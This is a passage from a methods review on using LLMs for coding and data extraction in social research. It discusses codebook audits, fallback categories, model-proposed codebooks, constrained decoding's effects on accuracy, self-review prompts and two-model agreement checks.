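In these experiments, any disagreement with the human labels counted as a model error, but the codebook or the labels may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to identify the cause. They applied it to the codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith had used, with Llama 3.3 70B as the coder.

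They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each of the twelve categories using 573 labelled reports. "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404. Human coders had assigned 50 reports to it. The model assigned about 54, 21 of them correctly, so precision was 39% and recall was 42%.

Tai and Li next checked which categories the model confused. Of the 50 reports that belonged in "Other", the model put 30% in Assassination and 12% in Terrorism. It also put some reports of riots, assassinations and terrorism in "Other". For each main pattern of error, they read five to ten reports alongside the codebook entries and attributed the pattern to one of four sources.

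| Source of the error | What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A clear rule supports the human label | Improve the prompt or change the model |
| Codebook | The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the intended meaning is clear enough to state | Rewrite the rule |
| Reference labels | The rule supports the model's answer, or similar texts have different human labels | Recheck the labels |
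| Unsettled concept | The definition doesn't determine the answer, and only a new rule could | Have an expert decide what the category should mean |

The problem with "Other" came from the codebook, which told coders to use the category when an event "does not fit into the other categories" but gave hardly any positive signs to look for. The Assassination entry had a related defect, because its definition required deliberate targeting but a clarification also allowed the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. The model could therefore label an unexplained killing as an assassination with some support from the codebook.

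Tai and Li first rewrote "Other" to apply when the report says too little about the perpetrator and target to assign another category, or when the event falls outside all of them. They also ruled out "Other" when another category plausibly applies. In a second revision, they limited "Assassination" to cases where the report indicates that someone had singled out the victim, and moved other unexplained deaths to "Other".

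They tested both revisions on 1,045 reports they hadn't used to find the problems or write the new rules. The last column compares the final codebook with the original.

| Category | Original F1 | "Other" rewritten | Both entries rewritten | Total change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 | +0.106 (0.031 to 0.185) |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 | +0.046 (0.005 to 0.090) |
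| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 | +0.033 (−0.027 to 0.088) |
| Average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |

Rewriting "Other" alone raised its F1 by 0.058, but the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.129, so this step might have had no effect. The evidence for the two revisions together is stronger. Of the 100 reports that belonged in "Other", the model put 42 there with the original codebook and 53 with the final one. It also coded riots better, although nobody had edited the "Riot" entry. This is probably because the stricter rule for "Other" stopped the model from putting riots there.

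The average over all categories barely changed, partly because another category got worse. Recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%, or about six of 78 reports. It is hard to say whether those six are new errors, because Tai and Li had already found that this category's reference labels were inconsistent. Coders had labelled near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li left the category's entry unchanged because rewriting it to match inconsistent labels might have raised F1 without improving the measurement.

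A codebook revision that helps one model can harm another. The new rules for political violence also improved Gemma 4 31B's results, with a gain of 0.052 for "Other". But on a second codebook, about how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for one category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Llama's average over all four categories fell by 0.035. A researcher who changes models should therefore test the codebook again.

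Human coders may also know much that no document records. The original team for the credit-claiming codebook reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, after several rounds of training and revision. Tai and Li cite another study in which independent coders with only the released codebook reached about 0.43. A model is in much the same position as those coders, so some of its apparent failures may come from rules that the original team discussed but never wrote down.

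### Writing the fallback category

Without a fallback category, the model has to assign a substantive category even to texts that fit none of them, but a model given a fallback may overuse it, as models did with the added "Unknown" option.

With the violence codebook, the model missed some texts that belonged in the fallback category and wrongly put others there. With the credit-claiming codebook, it mainly overused the fallback category, "Descriptive", which is for statements that assign neither credit nor blame. On the development set, the model used this category 70 times, 41 of them correctly. The cause was a clarification that placed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do under "Descriptive", even though the general guidance allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions.

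Under Tai and Li's revised rule, such wording doesn't make a statement descriptive if the statement also credits a specific actor. On 321 new statements, F1 for sharing credit with others rose by 0.064 (interval 0.017 to 0.115), while F1 for "Descriptive", the fallback category, fell slightly from 0.623 to 0.605. A researcher who looked only at the fallback category would have rejected a revision that raised the average over all four categories from 0.651 to 0.679.

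A rule such as "use Other if nothing else fits" requires the model to rule out every other category, whereas the model can check directly whether a report identifies a perpetrator and a target. The revised "Other" still combines reports that give too little information with events that the codebook doesn't cover. With a separate label for each, the researcher would know whether to look for a fuller report or consider a new category, though Tai and Li didn't test this.

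The share of texts that belong in the fallback category also affects how often its label is right. Tai and Li used samples with similar numbers of texts per category where possible. "Other" made up about 10% of their test reports but 6.5% of the full collection, and "Descriptive" made up about 31% of the test statements but 60.5% of the collection. Recall should carry over to the full collection if the sampled texts are typical of their categories, but precision may not, because it depends on how many texts from other categories the model could mislabel. A researcher who tests on a balanced sample should reweight the results to the real proportions before estimating how many of the final labels are wrong.

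### When the model writes the category list

A researcher without a codebook may ask the model to propose categories from a sample of texts. This can save a lot of reading, but it also makes it easy to skip deciding what to measure. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith point out that human coders would ask about an unclear category, whereas a model can label texts even if nobody has defined the category.

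*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) compared the category lists that eight models wrote. The researchers used 668 interviews from one organisation, divided into six topics. For each topic, every model received the same 15 interviews and the same instructions, which asked for as few well-separated codes as possible, with definitions and rules for inclusion and exclusion. The researchers added a fallback code and told the models not to write one.

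GPT-4.1 wrote 15 codes per topic on average, and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. GPT-4.1 had three codes for workload, one of which combined the intensity of work with whether people could sustain it. Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for sustainability, working hours, causes of workload, time for recovery, and stress or energy. Researchers using GPT-4.1's list couldn't report how often employees mentioned long hours, because it had no code for them.

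The models also disagreed about which codes described something with levels, such as low to high satisfaction. For interviews on employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned levels to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek assigned them to none of its 27. Anyone who accepted these decisions automatically would not notice that they determine whether each code is reported as an average score or a simple count.

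Each model then coded all 13,166 passages three times with its own list and three times with Opus's list. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model on its own list averaged between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model. Between different models using Opus's list, it was only about 0.69. A researcher who ran one model several times could conclude from the high agreement that the coding was settled, even though another model would apply the same categories differently.

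Models didn't apply their own category lists any more consistently than the list Opus wrote. The researchers had no human coding for comparison, so they can't say which list was best or which answers were right. Each model wrote only one list per topic, and some of the differences might have appeared even between two lists by the same model. Passages that neither coder labelled count as agreement, and when using their own lists, the models left a quarter to two fifths of all passages uncoded, partly because some outputs were incomplete.

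These lists are safer to use as drafts. A researcher can ask two or more models for a list from the same sample, look for topics that one model splits and another treats as a single code, and decide which distinctions the study needs. In the workload example, someone interested in burnout would want to code recovery time and stress separately from working hours, and would have to write rules for passages that mention all three.

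## What does a fixed answer format guarantee, and what does it cost?

A researcher who has settled on a codebook or a set of fields can enforce it with constrained decoding. Every answer then has the required form, with the few exceptions mentioned earlier. Constrained decoding works by changing the probabilities of the model's next token, so it can also change which answer the model gives.

### Blocking some tokens and rescaling the rest

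At each step, the model computes its token probabilities as usual. The software then works out which tokens could continue a permitted answer and sets the probability of all others to zero, a step engineers call masking. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the software divides each by their sum. It picks a token from the new distribution and repeats the procedure for the next one.

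Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for the new probability of a permitted token. In slightly simpler notation, it is

P_C(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ

Here C is the constraint, and Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at step t. A blocked token has probability zero.

Suppose a model is coding a text and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "none of these", 0.27 to category A and 0.18 to category B. If the software permits only A and B, their total probability, Z, is 0.45, so A's probability becomes 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60 and B's becomes 0.40. The output is now "A", with no sign that the model's most likely answer was "none of these". Even a researcher who saw the rescaled probabilities would find 60% for A, more than twice the original figure.

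If the original probabilities are accurate, neither category fits 55 of every 100 such texts. Taking the most probable answer would then give 55 correct answers without the mask and 27 with it. The other 73 answers would be valid but wrong, like the false labels that the forced list added in the earlier 1,000-item example.

Masking one token at a time can also distort longer answers. Suppose the permitted labels are "trade union" and "tax policy", and without masking the model would write "trade deficit" with probability 0.55, "tax policy" with 0.40 and "trade union" with 0.05. Both "trade" (0.60) and "tax" (0.40) can begin a permitted label, so the software blocks neither. If "trade" is chosen, the software must block "deficit", and only "union" can follow. The output is therefore "trade union" 60% of the time, although the unmasked model was eight times as likely to write "tax policy".

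Rescaling whole answers instead of single tokens would give "tax policy" 89%. But Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that calculating this exactly is impractical in general, so existing methods only approximate it. Giving each category a one-token code, such as 1 or 2, avoids this problem because the whole choice then takes a single step. However, the small models He and colleagues tested coded less accurately with generic labels.

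### When masking can't lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower expected accuracy if the software permits the right answer and everything else stays the same. That includes the prompt, the required format and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Expected accuracy here is the probability of producing the right answer, y*. Masking divides that probability by the Z of each step:

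P_C(y*) = P_θ(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P_θ(y*)

No Z is greater than one, so the result can't be smaller than the original probability. It is larger if the software blocks any token the model might have picked on the way to the right answer. In the example with two categories, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.27 to 0.60 if that answer is A, but falls from 0.55 to zero if it is "none of these", because the list doesn't contain that option.

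The guarantee also holds when the software always takes the most probable token. If the model would have produced the right answer without enforcement, each token of that answer was already the most probable, and it stays the most probable when other tokens are blocked.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint and tested them on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Constraint | What it restricts | Example | Effect on accuracy |
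|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The layout | JSON with an "answer" field that may hold any text | Large if the output was often unreadable before, otherwise close to zero |
| Validity | The possible answers | Exactly four letters, or a whole number from 0 to 999 | Gains of up to 17.4 points |
| Reasoning | The working | A solution that must begin with "Let's think step by step" | Usually a gain, but a loss of 6.6% for one model on competition maths |

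The gain of 17.4 points comes from a task in which models join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B wrote out its working and then gave the answer in JSON. Its accuracy was 53.6% both without enforcement and when the software enforced only the JSON. When the software also required the answer to have exactly four letters, accuracy rose to 71.0%. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, but gave the answer as "oya". With four letters required, it wrote "oyaa". The constraint could correct this slip because every right answer has four letters.

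A category list is also a validity constraint, but it rarely contains such a helpful clue. Nguyen and colleagues had four small Qwen models label film reviews as Positive or Negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because the models already followed the instruction and the software had almost nothing to block.

Some of the largest gains from enforcing a format depend on strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on a set of school maths problems when the prompt only requested JSON, and 86.7% when software enforced the format and a numerical answer. The scoring program could read only 0.2% of the outputs produced without enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues found that models often wrapped their JSON in the marks that set off code in a document, or wrote an explanation before it. A short program could recover many of these answers without enforcement.

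### Right answers that the software blocks

A schema can rule out the correct answer even if it has no category list. If a date field requires a year, month and day, and the article gives only "March 2019", the model has to invent a day. If the sample size must be a single whole number, the model can't report that it varied between 112 and 118 across analyses. Each field therefore needs a permitted value for missing information, such as one of the named failure states described earlier, and a type broad enough to hold what the documents contain.

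The proof also counts only one exact string as the right answer, but a reader would accept several versions. Suppose a review is Neutral, and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to an opening quotation mark that would lead to "Neutral" in quotes. It gives 0.15 to Neutral without quotes and 0.20 to Positive. If the software blocks the quotation mark, Positive becomes more likely than Neutral, at 0.57 to 0.43, even though the model would most likely have written the right label without the block.

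A mismatch between the wording of the prompt and the enforced format can reduce accuracy. In one condition of Nguyen and colleagues' test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the software permitted only alternatives such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 points lower than without enforcement, although the alternatives mean much the same. The labels in a schema should therefore match those in the prompt exactly.

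A similar mismatch might explain a puzzling result from Ray. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. All its entries were valid whether the prompt requested the format or software enforced it, but enforcement lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 incorrect entries with enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

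If the model had already been writing entries that the software permitted, enforcement should have made no difference. But a program that checks JSON usually accepts any spacing and field order, while the software that enforces it may permit only one arrangement. Ray doesn't identify the cause. In another of Ray's tests, one model's accuracy under enforcement depended on which of two programs ran it, so the software can affect the result.

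Enforcing a format can even stop a model from taking an action. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a system that let models call tools and enforced a JSON schema. The open-weight models stopped calling tools but still produced output that matched the schema, because the mask that enforced the schema blocked the tokens needed to begin a call. A researcher who asks a model to look up each article in a database and return a JSON record could therefore receive complete records from a model that never searched the database.

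Researchers can easily test the schema before coding begins by running the reference answers for a sample through it. If the schema rejects a reference answer, the model can't give that answer.

### The dispute over the cost to accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned less well under format restrictions, especially stricter ones. Many researchers blamed masking. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, point out that studies have since tended to report only harm or only benefit, often from poorly matched comparisons.

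To find the cause, Lee and colleagues separated asking for a format from enforcing it. They gave models maths, science and logic problems and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it when the prompt only requested the format.

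Asking for a fixed format seems to reduce accuracy partly because the model writes out less of its reasoning. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed most. Telling a model to be brief can cause similar problems.

Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in invalid formats. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so a research pipeline that discards invalid outputs might have benefited, despite the average loss of 1.6 points.

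Three of the four commercial models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format, and enforcing JSON did not generally lower their scores. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on maths when software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON. JSON is therefore the safer choice for this model, and any other enforced format needs its own test.

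Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. On 200 school maths problems, requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B's free-form answers scored only 27.2%, against its usual 92% or so, because it used up its token limit on reasoning before reaching an answer. This made the requested format look much better than it was, so Verma repeated the test with reasoning mode off.

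All three studies tested Qwen3-8B with JSON on maths problems. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Study | Problems | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition maths | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Verma | School maths | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | School maths | – | 56.7 | 90.9 |

In the three results, enforcement seems to lower the same model's score by 6.5 points, lower it by 1.2 or raise it by 34.2. The gain is so large because Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable output as wrong, and their program could read only 62.6% of the JSON that the model wrote without enforcement. The studies also used different prompts and schemas, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed. None of the three results can replace a test with a researcher's own schema.

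Verma's loss of 25.3 points is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, because they assume that the reasoning before the answer stays the same, and a format that applies to the whole output can change that reasoning. If the prompt merely asks for JSON, the model can still work through the problem first, but it has no room to do so if software requires the output to begin with an opening brace and the schema has only an answer field.

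Ray's arithmetic puzzles are consistent with this. When the prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it, 33% of the outputs were valid, and one in ten of these had the right answer. About 43% of the invalid outputs had the right answer. Enforcement made every output valid, but 5.3% were right. The models may have been solving the puzzles in text that the schema ruled out, although Ray doesn't report what the invalid outputs looked like.

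Even among Ray's small models, enforcing the format didn't always reduce accuracy. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more accurate under enforcement because it handled JSON so badly when the prompt merely requested it. But the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

One remedy is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer to the required format in a second request. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average compared with answering in the format directly. Of 72 comparisons, 42 improved significantly and two got worse. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens. Models that reason before they answer already separate the two steps. Turning reasoning on improved 43 comparisons but worsened 11. In a small trial by Ray, models that solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards were right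 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they had to answer directly in a schema with only an answer field.

Verma found that enforcement also made generation take 5% to 27% longer, which matters little for most research projects.

Competition problems need much more working than most coding and extraction tasks, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects for simple extraction. The choice of format can still affect extraction results, however. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues asked 13 open models to extract items such as names from short texts and return them as JSON, XML or plain field-value pairs. F1 changed by 2 to 46 points depending on the format.

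### Large extraction schemas

Long documents and schemas with many fields cause other problems. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in JSON schemas from 35 PDF documents, with 12,867 reference values prepared by human annotators. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows how often the output was valid when the prompt contained the schema but no software enforced it.

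| Documents | Fields in the schema | Average length of the correct output, in tokens | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 | 90% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 | 67% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 | 39% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,200 | 62% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 24,400 | 0% |

Output length mattered more than document length. Credit agreements averaged 137 pages, but the only failures on them came from the two Claude models' 100-page limit on PDFs. The schema for research papers has only 16 fields, but some are lists, and a typical paper had about 310 list items, many of them references. A researcher extracting data for a systematic review could run into the same problem with a short schema that asks for every outcome in every study arm.

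Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the test with the developers' own format enforcement. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, even though the feature is meant to guarantee validity, mainly because the developers' systems rejected some schemas as too complex or too large. All of the systems rejected the résumé schema, which models had filled in validly 26 times out of 42 when it was only part of the prompt.

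Results were mixed for the schemas that the systems accepted. With enforcement, GPT-5.2's share of correct fields for research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Summed across models, the number of correct fields outside the résumés hardly changed, from 604 to about 608. The overall decline therefore comes almost entirely from the rejected résumé schema and is weak evidence that enforcement makes models read documents less accurately.

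Valid files also contained many errors. In those produced without enforcement, only 72.9% of fields were correct, even though these files tended to come from the easier documents. Part of the shortfall is due to strict scoring of lists, where one missing or misplaced item could make the whole list count as wrong.

Splitting a large schema into several requests with fewer fields would shorten each output. Ferguson and colleagues suggest this for future research but didn't test it. Newer models can probably handle longer outputs, so it makes sense to try the full schema on the longest documents before splitting it.

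### Restricting a model that should answer "None"

Lee and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to constraints that determine which answers a model can give, rather than how it writes them. Category lists are constraints of this kind, as are the lists of ten software tools in *Repair, Not Improvement*, an earlier-described study by a different Lee, where models could also answer "None".

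Lee used the same prompt in three conditions. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it after one line. In the third, the software also restricted that line to the ten names and "None". Lee fully tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, five times each in English and Korean. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

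| Model and language | "None" is right: free | "None" is right: one line | "None" is right: restricted | A tool is right: free | A tool is right: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
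| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

When "None" was right, restricted answers were up to 29.5 points less accurate than free answers. The loss was statistically clear in four of the six rows, and no row showed a clear gain. When a tool was right, restricted answers were more accurate in every row. The 0.6B and 1.7B models gained partly because the restriction made them name a tool more often, whether or not one was suitable. The 4B model gained because its free answers often named several tools, which counted as wrong, and the restriction forced it to name one.

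Compared with the one-line condition, the restriction turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None". Of these, 545 had been unreadable and 153 had been readable but wrong. Lee also checked whether the scoring rule had marked correct decisions as wrong. The rule required "None" to come before any tool's name, so an answer that mentioned a tool first and then declined would have counted as wrong. Lee found no such answers among the 698.

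The restriction also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, which the count of repairs leaves out. Across the six rows, the models made 6,000 attempts at requests where the correct answer was "None". They got 3,537 right in the one-line condition and about 3,059 with the restriction. If 698 answers became correct, about 1,176 must have gone from correct to wrong. Each of these wrong answers named an unsuitable tool, and a program would have accepted it.

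This result is also consistent with the proof, even though "None" was on the list. An unrestricted answer could count as correct if it contained "None" within a longer phrase, but the restricted software accepted only the bare word. A model that would have begun with other words had to start with a permitted name instead, and the most probable one could be a tool. For the 1.7B and 4B models, the more probability the restriction blocked at the first token, the more likely it was to change a correct "None" to a tool. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

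The size of these losses may not carry over to larger models. In English, the loss was 29.5 points for the smallest model, 26.5 for the middle one and 8.8 for the largest, but three sizes from one model family can't establish a trend. Lee tested no large commercial models. Lee did test 13 other small models, but without the full free condition, so their total loss is unknown. The models also received the prompt as plain text to continue, not in the chat format that most researchers use. In chat format they produced far fewer unreadable answers, so a restriction would have fewer to fix.

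However, masking works the same way for a model of any size. If a strong model gives a probability of 0.55 to an answer missing from the list, masking still removes that answer. If it gives more probability to a different wording of the fallback category, it may end up choosing a substantive category instead. These errors are probably less common in models that follow instructions well, because those models put little probability on blocked tokens. A researcher can check this by coding the same sample with and without enforcement and comparing how often the model uses the fallback category correctly.

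### Which figures to report

Ray recommends separately reporting the share of outputs that are valid, the accuracy, and the share of answers that are valid but wrong. The table shows why, using percentages of all answers before and after enforcement. For the tool calls, the last column is the share of valid answers minus the share of correct ones.

| Test | Valid | Correct | Wrong but valid |
|---|---|---|---|
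| Ray, calendar entries, 1.5B model | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 48.0 | 8.5 → 52.0 |
| Ray, short puzzles, 3B model | 82.6 → 98.9 | 39.0 → 23.7 | 43.6 → 75.2 |
| Verma, tool calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 | 32.5 → 42.5 |

Accuracy fell sharply in the first two tests, but a report that gave only the share of valid outputs would show no change in the first and an improvement in the second. Reporting only accuracy would hide a problem in the third test, where enforcement raised accuracy by 5.5 points but false answers that a program would accept rose by 10. Verma also tested two models whose tool calls were already valid every time, and enforcement changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

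Researchers should also state how they scored correct answers that broke the required format, and whether the model could reason before the format applied. They should count abstentions separately and include the schema and the name of the software that enforced it.

Enforcing the format leaves no invalid answers to inspect, so a researcher should also run a sample without enforcement and read the answers that break the format. Some will be broken JSON that a short program could repair. Others may show that the model often gives an answer missing from the list, such as "none of these" or "both", which the researcher can add before coding the full dataset.

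## Do requests for reasons, quotations or a second look catch errors?

An answer is easier to check when it comes with evidence. Researchers therefore ask models to explain their reasoning, quote the passage they relied on, or review their first answer. The extra text may improve the answer or help a reader notice a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Step-by-step and self-review prompts in data extraction

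A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, and a self-review prompt asks it to look for and correct problems in an answer. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested both prompts on 36 trials from a Japanese sepsis guideline. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the trials as PDFs and extracted 504 background details, such as eligibility criteria, and 208 outcome figures, such as numbers of deaths.

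In each of three sessions, the researchers ran the original prompt, then a version that began "Let's think step by step", and then a version followed by "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." For background details, the step-by-step prompt changed the share of error-free entries by −1.4 to +0.6 percentage points, and self-review raised it by 1.1 to 3.4 points. The scoring was lenient, since an entry counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was correct.

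Outcome figures were harder to get right. With the original prompt, 80.7% of Claude's were error-free, compared with 64.4% of ChatGPT's and 27.8% of Gemini's. The self-review prompt raised Gemini's error-free share to 63.0%, by far the largest effect of any prompt in the study. The table of outcome figures from the first session suggests why.

| Model | Missing values: original | Missing values: self-review | All errors: original | All errors: self-review |
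|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 77 | 77 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 41 | 31 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 73 | 143 | 80 |

Gemini had left out about two thirds of the figures, so when asked to review its answers, it mostly filled gaps. ChatGPT and Claude left out more figures after reviewing theirs. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because ChatGPT's outcome figures were consistent across sessions only 44.8% of the time. Oami and colleagues also describe a modest improvement for Claude that doesn't appear in the first session's results. Even with self-review, Gemini did worse than Claude did with the original prompt, so a researcher would have gained more by switching to Claude.

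Across all models, missing or incorrect values made up 91.4% of errors. Fabrications made up 3.9% to 10.0% of the errors in outcome figures, depending on the model, so a reviewer who looked only for invented numbers would have missed most errors. Fabrication was more of a problem in Gemini's background details, where self-review reduced invented entries in the first session from 11 to 1. The step-by-step prompt did not reduce fabrication in outcome figures. The three models together fabricated 13 figures with it and 5 without it, but these numbers are too small to show that the prompt caused the increase.

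These models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason before answering without being asked. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports an accuracy of 72.6% for a system using GPT-4o and 75.3% for one using o3, a reasoning model. The two systems worked on different sets of articles, so comparing the figures doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The paper still describes the extraction of numbers as inadequate. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested the more recent GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but gave both the same single prompt, so their results can't show whether asking such models to review their answers still helps.

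### A second pass that looks for known mistakes

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) wrote a more specific request than "Find problems with your answer", which doesn't describe what a problem looks like. They had GPT-4o code 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed how new projects were doing. The model marked whether each of six codes applied to an email and gave a short reason for each decision.

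On a test set of 120 emails, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. For each code, the researchers then read 60 emails from the full collection that the model had labelled with it. The label was wrong in 53% of these emails for "Mentor Engagement" and 47% for "Technical and Market". Most of the mistakes were misinterpretations, such as applying "Mentor Engagement" because an email mentioned a mentor's opinion, which the definition excluded. Others involved what the researchers call meta-discussion, where the email debated whether a criterion should count at all and didn't use it to judge the project.

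Dunivin and colleagues described both mistakes in a second prompt. In a separate request, GPT-4o received the email, the code's definition and the reason from the first pass, and decided whether to keep the label. It reviewed only the four codes with the most false labels, and only emails to which the first pass had applied one of them. The counts in the table follow from the rates that the researchers report for the 60 emails per code.

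| Code | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels lost | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 47% → 81% |
| Technical and Market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 53% → 81% |
| Cultural Alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 73% → 91% |
| Policy Compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 80% → 91% |

Precision, in the last column, rose for every code. Recall could only fall or stay the same, because the second pass checked only positive labels and couldn't add any that the first pass missed. For "Mentor Engagement", the second pass removed a quarter of the correct labels. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a label because of one bad reason even when the email also contained a good one, despite two instructions in the prompt not to do this.

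The results in the table may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same 60 emails per code to identify the mistakes and to test the prompt that described those mistakes. When they estimated the effect on the whole process using 150 randomly chosen emails, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for "Mentor Engagement", from 0.52 to 0.69 for "Technical and Market", and by 0.05 or less for the other two codes.

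The two large gains are probably too high. For "Mentor Engagement", 4.7% of the 150 emails had the label before the second pass and 3.3% after it. Multiplying these shares by the precision in the table gives correct labels on about 2.2% of all emails before (4.7% × 47%) and 2.7% after (3.3% × 81%). But the second pass only removes labels, so it can't increase the number of correct ones. The discrepancy arises because the label is rare, so one or two emails in the random sample can change the result considerably.

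In the audit, the second pass removed 67 of the 88 wrong labels, but also 12 of the 152 correct ones. It is less certain that the list of known mistakes was responsible, since the researchers didn't try a general request to review the same labels. They recommend making the first pass inclusive, so that it misses few relevant texts, and using the second to remove those wrongly included. When a code applies to many texts, they suggest also checking a sample of the texts the first pass left out. In their study, only 15% of the decisions were positive, so reviewing just those required far fewer requests than repeating the whole task.

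### Agreement between two models

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its first mistake. Researchers can instead give the same task to two models from different developers and check by hand the cases where the models disagree, as they would with two human coders.

Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, describe an experiment that compared answers from GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On the test set, the models agreed on 342 answers (87%), and 94% of those were correct. On the 49 answers where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Disagreement was therefore a good sign of error, but checking only the disagreements would have missed about 21 wrong answers on which both models agreed.

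The models then criticised each other's answers where they disagreed, and came to agree on another 25, of which 76% were correct. This cut the number of disagreements the researchers had to settle by hand from 49 to 24, but about 6 of the new agreements were wrong, and there was no longer a disagreement to draw attention to them. Agreement that two models reach independently is stronger evidence than agreement after they have seen each other's answers.

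Newer models also share mistakes. Vivekanantha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 details from each of eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer for 56 of the 384 details and Gemini for 58. Both models failed on the same 45 details, compared with about 8 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

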